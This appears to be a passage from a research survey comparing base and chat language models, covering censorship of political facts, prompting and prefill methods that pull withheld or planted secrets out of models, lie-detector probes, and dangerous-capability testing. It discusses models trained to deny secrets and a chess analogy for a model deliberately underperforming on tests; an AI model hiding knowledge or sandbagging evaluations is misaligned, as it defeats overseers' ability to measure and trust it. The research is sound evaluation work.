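| Tülu, preference training | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
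| Meta's chat version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

Every chat version did worse than its base model. Within the Tülu recipe, supervised fine-tuning lowered performance less than preference training did. Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral models showed the same pattern for calibration. Each model received instructions in its own format and without examples, so some of the difference may come from the prompt. In practice, a chat model that can run code could call a random-number generator.

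No such tool exists for originality. In a small poetry contest, the 70B base model and two chat versions each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, and people compared the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, which would happen in about one in 81 contests if the three models were equally original. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and people preferred its poem overall on one topic.

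The judges' preferences correlated with pleasantness (average rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). If the people who rank answers for preference training have similar tastes, the training will favour pleasant poems over original ones, even when the base model can write both. Four topics are too few to establish this, but it fits the results of the long games, where the chat models underestimated how likely people are to retaliate or show distrust.

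## Can few-shot prompting bring out knowledge that a chat model withholds?

Post-training can narrow which facts a model states as well as how it writes. Chat models from several Chinese developers often refuse to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and similar subjects, or answer them falsely. Many of these models answer far more accurately when the prompt begins with 16 questions and answers on other subjects, or when an evaluator leaves out the chat template. But the gains vary a lot between models, and a fluent answer to a document-like prompt may be a guess.

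### Why a chat model may not state a fact

If the model does not hold the fact, no prompt can bring it out. But a few-shot prompt whose examples all end in definite answers will usually still produce a definite answer, such as an invented birthday.

A chat model may also have learned to abstain when it is unsure. The base model's answers then show whether the chat model had a likely answer to withhold. If 40 of 50 sampled answers agree on one date and the base model is well calibrated on similar questions, the chat model withheld an answer with about an 80% chance of being right. If the 50 answers include 30 different dates, the chat model was right to abstain.

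Developers can also train a model to refuse a question or to give an approved answer. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) call refusals and canned denials *hard censorship*, and the omission or downplaying of key points *soft censorship*. They found widespread censorship, mostly tailored to a provider's domestic audience. A base model has not had this training, so it may still state a censored fact if its pretraining text contained it. Similarly, a model's refusal to answer questions on a dangerous subject is no evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

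Finally, researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to know something and deny it, to test methods of uncovering secrets. The original base model never learned the secret, so the evaluator has to try unusual prompts on the fine-tuned model itself. For censored facts, testing both versions is useful, because the base model's answers show what the model learned in pretraining, and a test of the chat model's own weights shows how much of that remains after post-training.

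### Censored, or never learned?

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine chat models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of them, while the Llama and GPT models refused at most 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

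That answer could mean that the model was trained to mislead, or that it never learned who Liu was and made something up. Pan and Xu point out that decades of internet censorship have left gaps in the Chinese text available for pretraining. To test whether these gaps were the cause, they asked the same questions in English. The models refused less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and other models, so the gaps can't explain most of the refusals. The test covered only refusals and doesn't explain the invented answers.

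Other evidence suggests that refusals come from training rather than ignorance. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed only the place that a request concerned. Chinese models refused much more often when the place was China than when it was a foreign or fictional one. They even tended to refuse help with peaceful gatherings in support of the government, which suggests that the restriction targets collective action and not just criticism. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of a DeepSeek-based model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. The copy with its weights rounded to 8 bits refused ten groups of topics, and the full-precision copy refused none of them. Rounding the weights cannot have removed that much knowledge and left the model otherwise working, so the 8-bit copy's refusals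 are weak evidence of what it knows.

Counting refusals also misses much of the censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) argues that refusal is no longer the main form, because models increasingly steer their answers instead. Removing a direction in the models' activations that corresponded to politically sensitive content led most of the models in the study to answer accurately. No prompt had supplied the facts, so the models must have held them already.

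*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers limited evidence about where the censorship comes from. Qwen2.5's base model was trained to reproduce the chat version's internal activations on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects but not to politically sensitive questions about China. A Llama-2 pair showed no such gap. These results are consistent with Qwen's post-training having introduced the sensitivity, but the paper cautions that the comparison cannot show intent.

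### Ninety questions about censored subjects

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of prompting in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet and the Falun Gong religious movement. They then had Qwen3-32B answer each question five times and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They counted refusals as half accurate, so the selection favoured questions that the model answered falsely over those it always refused.

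To establish the correct answers, the team collected facts from 20 responses per question by GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored on these subjects. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three responses and a second model judged it correct, which left more than 1,500 facts for the 90 questions. Another language model then scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and noted which facts the answer stated or contradicted.

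The table compares some of the methods on Qwen3-32B and on Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that always reasons before answering. "False" is the percentage of answers that contradicted at least one fact.

| Method | 32B: honesty score | 32B: false | 8B: honesty score | 8B: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 42.8 | 36.6 | 17.2 | 45.4 |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52.3 | 35.2 | 19.8 | 36.2 |
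| First words of the answer supplied | 53.4 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 48.3 |
| 16 solved examples | 66.1 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 48.4 |
| No chat template | 62.9 | 16.9 | 34.8 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 52.0 | 32.9 | 40.2 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 94.0 | 3.9 | 94.0 | 3.9 |

On the larger model, the solved examples raised the honesty score by 23 points, and leaving out the template raised it by 20. On the smaller model, the examples helped much less and did not reduce false answers. Fine-tuning worked best there, although the training data was unrelated to China and so could not have taught the model the facts.

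Repeating the question also helps, and it brings out much of what the larger model, Qwen3-32B, withholds in a single answer. Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten answers and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. By this measure, Qwen3-32B revealed 69% of the facts with plain questions and 86% with solved examples. The smaller model revealed 26% with plain questions, 50% with solved examples and 73% after fine-tuning.

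Both methods also worked on larger models. DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15.3 to 76.9 with examples and to 82.6 without the template. Qwen3.5-397B's score rose from 27.1 to only 50.5 with examples, but to 75.6 without the template, although Casademunt and colleagues say that the two methods perform very similarly on these models.

### Why the prompts worked

The 16 examples were TruthfulQA questions paired with the censored model's own correct answers. They may not have worked by demonstrating honesty, since random, unrelated chats in the same position also raised the honesty score considerably, and the benefit shrank with 32 examples instead of 16. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that censorship training has less effect once a model's context is full of earlier conversation, perhaps because that training mostly covered single questions. If so, few-shot prompting works differently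 here than it does for a base model, where examples show what kind of document to continue.

The prompt without a template left out the special tokens, but it also presented a transcript in which a "censored Chinese AI" avoids the question. After the transcript comes a comment that a more objective AI would have answered differently, and the text ends with the label "Unbiased AI:". Much of the gain may come from this label, because it indicates which character the model should write. Putting the same transcript inside a normal user message would separate the two effects, but Casademunt and colleagues do not report such a test.

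These experiments used chat models throughout. For a real base model there is a small test by Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*. He gave Qwen3-8B-Base a short heading, such as "Tiananmen Square events", and compared the probability of a true statement with those of false alternatives:

margin = log p(true statement) − highest log p(false statement)

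The margin was positive for 14 of 31 statements, whereas picking at random from one true and three false statements would give about eight. The model preferred the truth for eight of the nine neutral statements, but for only one of the five that Sanchez classed as provocative.

Sanchez concludes that the model suppresses the same knowledge when the framing is more heated. His examples do not quite support this, because the statements differ in content as well as tone. The neutral statement about Tiananmen is that the government sent troops against protesters in 1989, while the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre. The model may have learned one fact better than the other. The scores also sum log-probabilities over all tokens, which favours shorter statements. The test therefore shows that a base model does not reliably score true statements above false ones on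 these subjects, but it does not establish the cause.

### Secrets planted for an experiment

When a model censors political topics, an evaluator cannot be certain what it knows. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this problem by planting the knowledge themselves. They fine-tuned one group of chat models to hint at a secret word without saying it, another model to follow instructions hidden in an encoded string, and a third group to give advice suited to a user of one sex. All learned to deny their secret when asked. A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret from their output.

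The two best methods made the model complete an unfinished text. One started the assistant's reply with "My secret is:". The other had the model write the user's next message, starting from words such as "Yes, it's:". With these methods, the auditor identified the hidden instruction and the user's sex more than 90% of the time in each case. However, the auditor had five guesses at the instruction, and a random guess at the user's sex is right half the time.

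Both methods did poorly on the secret word, apparently because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that English token. Asking for the word in another language helped. Long prompts with examples of an assistant breaking its promises to keep secrets mostly failed in all three settings, though the team says more or different examples might work.

Methods that uncover planted secrets don't always uncover censored facts. Having the model write the user's next message lowered Qwen3-32B's honesty score on the political questions from 42.8 to 37.9, while giving it solved examples was among the best methods on those questions. Cywiński and colleagues planted each secret in a single round of fine-tuning, and commercial post-training may produce behavior that is harder or easier to get around.

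### How often do lie detectors accuse honest answers?

A model that can recognise its own false answers must hold some of the relevant knowledge. Casademunt and colleagues tested whether the censored models could do this by having them judge their own earlier answers. They either presented the answer as another model's work or asked the model to confess in the same conversation. They also trained a probe on the models' internal activations. The table shows the percentage of untruthful and truthful answers that each method flagged as untruthful.

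| Method | 32B: untruthful | 32B: truthful | 8B: untruthful | 8B: truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging it as another model's answer | 80.9 | 8.3 | 95.5 | 29.0 |
| Confession | 77.6 | 27.0 | 20.5 | 51.6 |
| Probe | 85.7 | 43.0 | 68.7 | 3.2 |

Both methods also flag some truthful answers. If 30% of Qwen3-32B's answers were untruthful, 81% of the answers flagged by the first method would be untruthful, compared with 46% of those flagged by the probe. Real results would probably be worse, because the team left out answers that were hard to classify.

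Models judged answers more reliably when the answers did not appear to be their own, which fits the earlier finding that chat models are more confident in answers placed in the assistant's turn. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for withholding more directly by comparing DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 646 sensitive topics. According to Casademunt and colleagues, it found that R1 systematically suppressed or rewrote its reasoning in the final answers.

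### Knowledge or plausible text?

The main objection to relying on a base model's answers is that the model writes what a likely author would write, whether or not it is true. *TruthfulQA* (2021) uses the term *imitative falsehoods* for false statements that are likely given the training text. Its 817 questions were designed to draw such errors from GPT-3. Post-training made GPT-4 far more accurate on this test, so a base model's answer is not necessarily more honest than a chat model's.

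The same problem affects censored subjects. A label like "Unbiased AI:" makes criticism of the government a likely continuation, so a model with no information about an event could still write a convincing account of arrests and missing evidence. Removing a refusal does not make the answer accurate either. *R1dacted* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with R1-1776, Perplexity's retrained version, on 600 prompts about censored subjects. OpenAI's o3 judged the original more factual in 62.5% of cases. One language model's preference is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the less censored answer is true.

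To tell whether a model knows something or is only producing plausible text, an evaluator needs facts that can be checked and are hard to guess. Casademunt and colleagues use facts about Charter 08, a Chinese manifesto for democracy, and some are easier to guess than others. Anyone who has read that its author went to prison could guess that it criticizes one-party rule. A model that says the manifesto was based on Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 gives better evidence of knowledge, because that detail is hard to guess.

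Agreement between the answers to differently worded prompts, such as a news report, an encyclopedia entry and a list of questions, also helps to identify what the model knows. A known fact should mostly stay the same under changes in wording that would often alter an invented detail. Agreement isn't enough by itself, because a popular misconception can be just as consistent.

A comparison model that lacks the fact shows how much of an answer the prompt alone can produce. Cywiński and colleagues used their models from before they were trained to hold a secret. Information from inside those models did not help the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. A similar check would be useful for the prompt "My secret is:", because a model without a secret might invent one to finish the sentence. For political facts, a suitable comparison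 would be a model of similar ability whose training text ended before the event.

The last step is to subtract successful guesses. Suppose an evaluator has 40 questions about censored events, each with five possible answers. Asked directly, a chat model gets 4 right and refuses most of the rest. Given a few-shot document, it gets 26 right (65%). Blind guessing would yield 20%, but a comparison model that cannot know the answers gets 14 right (35%) with the same document, because the wording gives hints. If the chat model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others as well as the comparison model does, then

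0.65 = k + (1 − k) · 0.35, so k = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 0.46

The model therefore knows about 18 of the answers, not 26. Correcting only for blind guessing would have given 0.56, or about 22.

Now the evaluator rewrites each prompt in two other ways and counts a question only if the model gets it right all three times. The chat model passes on 17 questions (42.5%) and the comparison model on 3 (7.5%). The same formula gives

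k = (0.425 − 0.075) / (1 − 0.075) ≈ 0.38

or about 15 questions. This is a cautious estimate, since a model can know a fact and still miss it in one wording. By either estimate, the chat model knows many more of the answers than the 4 it gave when asked directly. The exact number is uncertain, because with 40 questions the 30-point gap on the first prompt has a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 51 points. With 400 questions and the same scores, it would be about 23 to 37.

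## Are today's base models free of chat training, and who can query them?

Evaluators often test a base model to find out what a network learned before chat training. Recent base models suit this purpose less well than older ones because their pretraining text probably contains chatbot output from the web, and some developers add instructions and model-written reasoning late in pretraining. Many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, publish a base version, but Microsoft and OpenAI have withheld theirs for some models. Developers of closed models usually release only the chat versions to the public.

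### Chatbot text on the web

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have posted chatbot transcripts, chatbot-written articles and code that calls chatbots. A model pretrained on web pages collected since then learns to predict this text, whether or not its developer wants that. Olmo 3's data, for example, include pages that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) crawled between September 2024 and June 2025. Ettinger and colleagues kept only the pages that a quality classifier scored highly, but a fluent chatbot answer could easily pass such a filter.

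Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, treat OpenAI's davinci-002 as a comparatively clean base model. They say nobody can rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on other models' output. They compare davinci-002 to steel made before the first atomic tests, which is free of fallout. Their argument is based on the model's history, since they did not measure how much chatbot text was in any model's training data. Davinci-002 is also old, so comparing it with a recent chat model mixes the effect of post-training with years of other changes.

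Informal samples from DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, posted in an online discussion, suggest how well a newer base model can imitate an assistant. In one prompt, the tester used a common chat layout to ask how to make a quick buck. The model opened the assistant's turn by itself, listed ways to earn money under bold headings and ended with a warning about scams. Another prompt imitated Python code that sends a question to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's continuation began with a statement that the speaker was an AI language model without personal wishes.

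The tester picked each sample from about two to ten candidates, mostly to avoid odd formatting. In one of roughly 30 responses, the supposed assistant wanted to kill the president. The prompts also clearly indicated a chatbot. The samples therefore show that the model can write as an assistant when the prompt indicates one, but not how often it would do so otherwise.

### What Ai2 adds on purpose

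The second route is deliberate. The table shows what Ai2 put into Olmo 3's midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, grouped by type.

| Type of text | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4 |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 |
| Code from public repositories | 10.0 |
| Rewritten Python code | 10.0 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 |
| Written-out reasoning | 8.3 |
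| Instructions with answers | 6.1 |

The last three rows add up to about 28 billion tokens. That is around 0.5% of the base model's training data, but it came near the end of training, when models memorise most strongly, according to earlier work that Ettinger and colleagues cite.

Chat models wrote much of this material. GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini supplied some of the reasoning. Another 1.1 billion tokens came from the supervised fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, so Olmo 3's base model was trained on text that Ai2 originally collected for post-training. Most of the remaining instruction data came from FLAN, an older collection that recasts existing benchmarks as instructions. The midtraining data of Olmo 3's predecessor also included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, according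 to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data.

The base model's final training stage, which uses long documents, reused the midtraining data for two thirds of its tokens. For the 7B model, another 16% came from documents containing tasks written by an Olmo 2 chat model.

Ettinger and colleagues tested the effect of the assistant-style data by running midtraining with and without the instructions and written-out reasoning, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including this data raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7. Scores rose in all six groups of tests, most in mathematics, from 43.1 to 48.7.

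Some of that gain may come from leaked test questions. The team ran this comparison before removing benchmark questions from its data, and FLAN turned out to be one of the most contaminated sources. Leaked questions do not always raise scores, however. The data contained all of GSM8K, yet the model scored better on that benchmark after the team removed the leaked questions, perhaps because they were formatted differently from the test questions.

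The multiple-choice questions made from Reddit threads had a narrower effect. In a smaller experiment with 10 billion tokens, replacing half of the web text with these questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8, while mathematics scores fell slightly. The experiment does not show whether the model learned facts from the Reddit threads or became better at answering multiple-choice questions, and either may have happened.

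Ai2 left the special tokens of chat templates out of Olmo 3's midtraining data and separated messages with blank lines instead. When midtraining examples included these tokens, the model produced them during tests, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0 because the scoring program could no longer find its answers. With the same template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.0. An evaluator who uses a chat template with Olmo 3's base model is therefore using tokens that the model has not seen in training, even though it has seen many conversations.

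### Base models that answer without examples

Most developers do not publish their data in such detail, so outsiders have to infer its contents from a model's behaviour. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the problem, correctly or not, or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time when the prompt contained only the problem. The Llama and DeepSeek models did so more often when the prompt presented a conversation between a user and an assistant.

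Mathematics problems are a favourable case because textbooks often print a solution after the problem. But all six models received the same problems, so the subject alone can't explain why Qwen stood out.

The team then measured accuracy on five mathematics tests for the two Qwen2.5-Math base models. The table shows the averages in per cent.

| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
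| Conversation between a user and an assistant | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| The problem alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

For these two models, the few-shot prompt that usually helps a base model did worse than a bare question. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used question-and-answer data from a chat model in pretraining. They suggest that each question and its answer may have appeared as one continuous text, which would make a bare question the prompt most similar to the training text. They could not inspect the data, but their hypothesis fits the results. It would also explain why Qwen2.5 did well with a bare instruction in the earlier comparison of prompts.

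*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) makes a related argument about reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5's pretraining used so much synthetic data that its base models already follow instructions and reflect on their own answers, so they may not represent base models in general. The paper's experiments therefore also include Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models. Much of the evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities comes from Qwen2.5, and it would have less to add if the base model had already been trained on a chat model's worked solutions.

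DeepSeek-V3-Base answered bare questions less often than any other model in the test, so Liu and colleagues called it "nearly pure". Yet when they presented the problems as a conversation, it sometimes wrote "Aha" or "wait" and rechecked its work, as reasoning models do. People also write this way, so the model may not have learned this from chatbot text. But a model that rarely answers bare questions could still have read a great deal of chatbot text.

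### What pretraining alone taught

Comparing a base model with its chat version on the same prompts measures the effect of that developer's post-training, which may be only part of the effect of all assistant-style training. Suppose a base model scores 43 when trained without instruction and reasoning data and 49 when trained with them, and its chat version scores 60. Post-training added 11 points, but assistant-style data added 17 in total. If another developer moved more of the same data into midtraining, its post-training would appear to add less even if the final model were identical.

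It is riskier to infer that a base model's behaviour reflects what people write. If Olmo 3's base model hedges, refuses a request, formats its answers as lists or repeats a factual error, it may have picked this up from GPT-4o-mini. If a few examples make the model behave like an assistant, that only weakly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the model has already trained on more than a billion tokens of post-training data.

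This last stage can greatly change mathematics scores. Ai2 tested one midtraining mix without mathematics, code or written-out reasoning, and another that emphasised them. Both runs started from the same kind of pretrained model and used 100 billion tokens, but the average mathematics score was 27.5 with the first mix and 60.8 with the second. Ordinary mathematics and code account for part of this gap, so it does not measure the effect of chat data. But both results are "base model" scores, so an evaluator who didn't know about the midtraining could wrongly attribute the gap to general pretraining.

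If a developer publishes a checkpoint from before midtraining, evaluators can test it to avoid the effects of data deliberately added during midtraining. The checkpoint would still be affected by chatbot text from the web. Avoiding that would require a model trained only on older text, which would also lack everything people have written since.

### Which developers publish base versions

Many models from 2024 and 2025 have base versions. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and 3, Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.1, Apertus, IBM's Granite 3.3, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and Xiaomi's MiMo. Some very large models also have base versions, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the trillion-weight Kimi K2.

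A model family may still lack base versions of its largest models. Binz and colleagues noted in 2026 that the latest Qwen generations have no base models in the larger sizes. A large base model from these generations might have predicted people's behavior better than Qwen2.5-72B did, but nobody outside the company could test this.

Microsoft has not released a base version of Phi-4, which Plečko and colleagues attribute to safety concerns. In *Base model*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mrfakename asked about a release. A member of Microsoft's team replied that safety guidelines made it difficult because the model "can say unwanted things" without post-training, and added that the team was trying but had no final plans. Another commenter doubted that Phi-4 had a real base model at all, because so much of its training data was synthetic. In a separate discussion, *base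 model*, Microsoft told mrfakename that it had no plan to release a base version of the smaller Phi-4-mini.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, also came only in post-trained form. Developers of closed models can give selected researchers access to a base model without publishing its weights. METR tested GPT-4's base model in its agent experiments, and *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) used it to simulate decision-makers. As the researchers expected, these were more unpredictable and more inclined to escalate than those based on chat models. Both cases involve a model from 2023, so they don't show that developers offer similar access to their current models.

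A model offered through a text-completion interface may not be a base model. Milička and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo in a completion mode, where it continued documents without a system prompt, but it had gone through RLHF like the chat version.

### Turning a chat model back into a text predictor

When no base version exists, a researcher can try to reconstruct one. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025) describes how Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, tried this. Clever prompts had not worked, so he fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on ordinary web text. He assumed that most of what the model learned in pretraining was still in its weights and that a small change would bring back its earlier behaviour.

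He used LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to an original weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. Morris chose a rank of 16, which gives B 16 columns and A 16 rows, so together they contain only 128,000 numbers. He changed three of the model's layers this way, training about 60 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model's total. Training used about 20,000 web documents and took four days on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

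The new model continued text without reasoning first and gave a wider range of responses, including instructions for building a weapon, which the original would refuse to give. It also reproduced passages from three of the six copyrighted books Morris tried. It is unlikely to have learned those passages from so few documents, so this is reasonable evidence that the chat weights still held them.

The result also weakens the safety case for withholding a base model when the chat weights are public. *Escalation Risks* points out that fine-tuning can remove refusals anyway, citing 2023 work by Yang and others and by Qi and others. Withholding the base version mainly adds cost and inconvenience. The case is stronger for a closed model, because outsiders cannot freely fine-tune its weights.

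Morris says that he recovered the base model's distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible continuations, "with some error". He does not claim to have recovered the original weights. OpenAI has not published the original model, so he cannot measure the error. A better fit to web text would not show how close he came, since many different models could fit 20,000 documents equally well.

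The reconstructed model kept some assistant behaviour. Given a transcript between a human and an assistant, it sometimes replied as a polite chatbot, and in the original chat template it could still reason, though less well. VentureBeat presents both as traces of alignment. The polite replies are ambiguous evidence, because DeepSeek-V3.1-Base wrote similar ones without any post-training. The reasoning matters more to an evaluator because, if reinforcement learning improved it, the reconstructed model may have abilities that the original base model lacked.

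A fair test would apply the same fine-tuning to a chat model whose base version is public. Morris planned to try instruct models such as Qwen's next. The evaluator could then measure how far the reconstruction is from the real base model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(token) · log [p(token) / q(token)]

averaged over many positions, where p is the real base model's probability and q the reconstruction's. Suppose that D is 0.50 for the chat model and 0.10 for the reconstruction. Fine-tuning would have removed 80% of the difference. The test should include questions as well as web text, because a model could match the original on news articles and still give answers with a chat model's overconfidence.

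Until such tests exist, a reconstructed model is useful for finding text and facts that a chat model retains but does not output. It can't replace the missing base model when measuring calibration, how well a model predicts human behaviour, or the gain from post-training, because these depend on exact probabilities or abilities that the fine-tuning may not have restored.

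## Which version do evaluators test, and which should count as the model's capability?

A developer testing a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, has to choose which version to test. A low score is reassuring only if nobody could get much better performance from the same weights. In 2024, AI safety researchers debated whether developers should therefore test base models too. At the time, Google DeepMind ran its capability tests on post-trained models, not base models.

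### A chess program that loses on purpose

The argument for testing base models starts from an imagined chess program. Its trainers reward it for putting up a good fight, but punish it whenever it beats them. The formula behind chess ratings shows how badly this distorts a test. A player rated R_A should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

points per game against a player rated R_B, where a win is worth one point. A program with a true strength of 2,400 should score 0.99 against an opponent rated 1,500. After this training it scores 0, so a rating based on its results would put it below the people it lets win. Yet it must still have much of its chess knowledge, because it couldn't give players of every level a close game without it.

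Post-training might similarly stop a language model from displaying an ability that remains in its weights. In that case, a test of the base model could reveal the ability.

But the chess program may also improve while it learns to lose. Suppose its strength was 1,800 before this training and is 2,400 afterwards. Testing the earlier version gives 1,800, and the later version loses to everyone, so neither test reveals the strength of 2,400. Similarly, testing a base model can only recover abilities that existed before post-training, and this limitation grows as developers move more of their computing to post-training.

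The analogy also depends on what developers reward. They want models that write good software, solve mathematics problems and complete long tasks, so post-training for these skills resembles rewarding the chess program for winning. The analogy fits better for subjects such as bioweapons and cybercrime, where developers train models to refuse. Even there, a refusal is easy to spot in a transcript, whereas the chess program's narrow loss looks like an honest failure, so the worrying case is a model that appears to try and does the task badly.

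### Why a helpful-only model is often the better test

Base models also do badly on long, open-ended tasks. GPT-4's base model did badly in METR's agent tests, although better prompts might have helped. A developer that tests only a base model could easily miss a dangerous ability that requires many steps.

A *helpful-only model* avoids both problems. Its developer trains it to follow instructions and perform well but not to refuse, so it has the skills that post-training adds without the restrictions. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for developers, treats access to this kind of model as the minimum for outside evaluators. It also recommends removing *inference-time mitigations*, safeguards that act while the model is in use, such as filters that block an answer. Ideally, evaluators could also fine-tune the model and apply reinforcement learning.

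The same recommendations include reading transcripts to find spurious failures and fix them. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, and the transcripts show that 20 of the 70 failures happened because a tool crashed. Leaving out those 20 runs raises the success rate from 30% to 37.5%. Fixing the tool and repeating the runs would be better, since the crashes may have occurred mostly on the harder tasks.

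One objection to helpful-only models is that they will assist with anything and may be much more capable than the base model, so a developer has to protect them from theft and misuse. However, a thief who stole the ordinary chat weights could probably make something similar with a little fine-tuning, so stealing the helpful-only version would mainly save the thief that work.

Removing refusals also leaves the other effects of post-training in place. A helpful-only model has still learned to write as an assistant, so it probably shares the chat version's limited variety and its weaker predictions of how people behave. An evaluator concerned about a model's ability to simulate particular people, for instance, has good reason to test the base model too.

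### Skills that appear in documents

Another argument for base models is that an ability learned from documents should show most clearly when the model is continuing a document. For example, most chess games in pretraining text are probably lists of moves in standard notation, and hardly any are conversations in which a user and an assistant take turns naming moves.

*OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) describes tests by the blogger Dynomight in which most language models played chess terribly. The exception was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Dynomight's explanation was that presenting the game as a chat makes the moves much worse. Extensive work on the prompts improved GPT-4o's results.

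A prompt's layout can matter even after fine-tuning. When GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model, chose the next move in thousands of partly played games, between about 5% and just over 25% of its moves were illegal, depending on the prompt. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which received an unfinished game record, the share was at most 0.25%. Fine-tuning the chat model separately on each prompt removed most of the differences between prompts that gave the whole game in one block. Prompts that split the game into a conversation, one move at a time, still led to more illegal moves. None of the fine-tuned versions was as reliable as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

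These results are weaker evidence for testing base models than they may seem. The instruct model had been instruction-tuned, so this was not a comparison of a base model with its chat version. More fine-tuning might also have closed the gap, and chess may be unusual because its standard notation is so common in training text. The results do support trying a document-like prompt on whichever version an evaluator tests, including a helpful-only one.

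### Capability within a budget

The disagreement is easier to resolve if capability refers to the best score that someone could obtain with limited resources:

C(W, B) = max S(W, e), over all methods e that cost at most B

W is a set of weights, and e is a method of elicitation, which may include any amount of further training. S(W, e) is the average score the method would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The budget B can cover money, computing, labelled data and expert time. C never falls as B grows, because a larger budget allows every method that a smaller one does.

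Any score from a method within the budget is a lower bound on C. For the pretrained weights, a few-shot prompt is a cheap method, and running the developer's full post-training and then asking the question is a very expensive one. Suppose a few-shot prompt costs $100 to develop and scores 52%, fine-tuning costs $5,000 and scores 61%, and full post-training costs $20 million and produces a chat model that scores 66%. The capability of the pretrained weights is then at least 52% with a budget of $1,000, at least 61% with $10,000 and at least 66% with $50 million.

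The few-shot score of 52% and the chat score of 66% are both compatible with a capability of 70%. If the budget covers both methods, the higher score is the better lower bound, and averaging the two would discard information. A smaller budget may allow only the few-shot prompt.

Someone who has only the chat weights cannot run the base model, so the base model's few-shot score is not a lower bound on the performance they can get. To match that score, they would have to find a prompt or fine-tuning method that works on the chat weights. If the developer has published both versions, anyone can use whichever works better, so an evaluator should treat them as one release and take the higher score.

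All of this concerns true average scores, whereas evaluators measure scores on a limited number of questions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

With 95% confidence, its true score under that method is at least about 52%, which an evaluator can safely use as a lower bound.

Choosing the best of many prompts introduces a larger error. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true score is 50% with every prompt. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 59% on average. In practice, the prompts share the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is somewhat smaller. Choosing the prompt on separate questions avoids this inflation.

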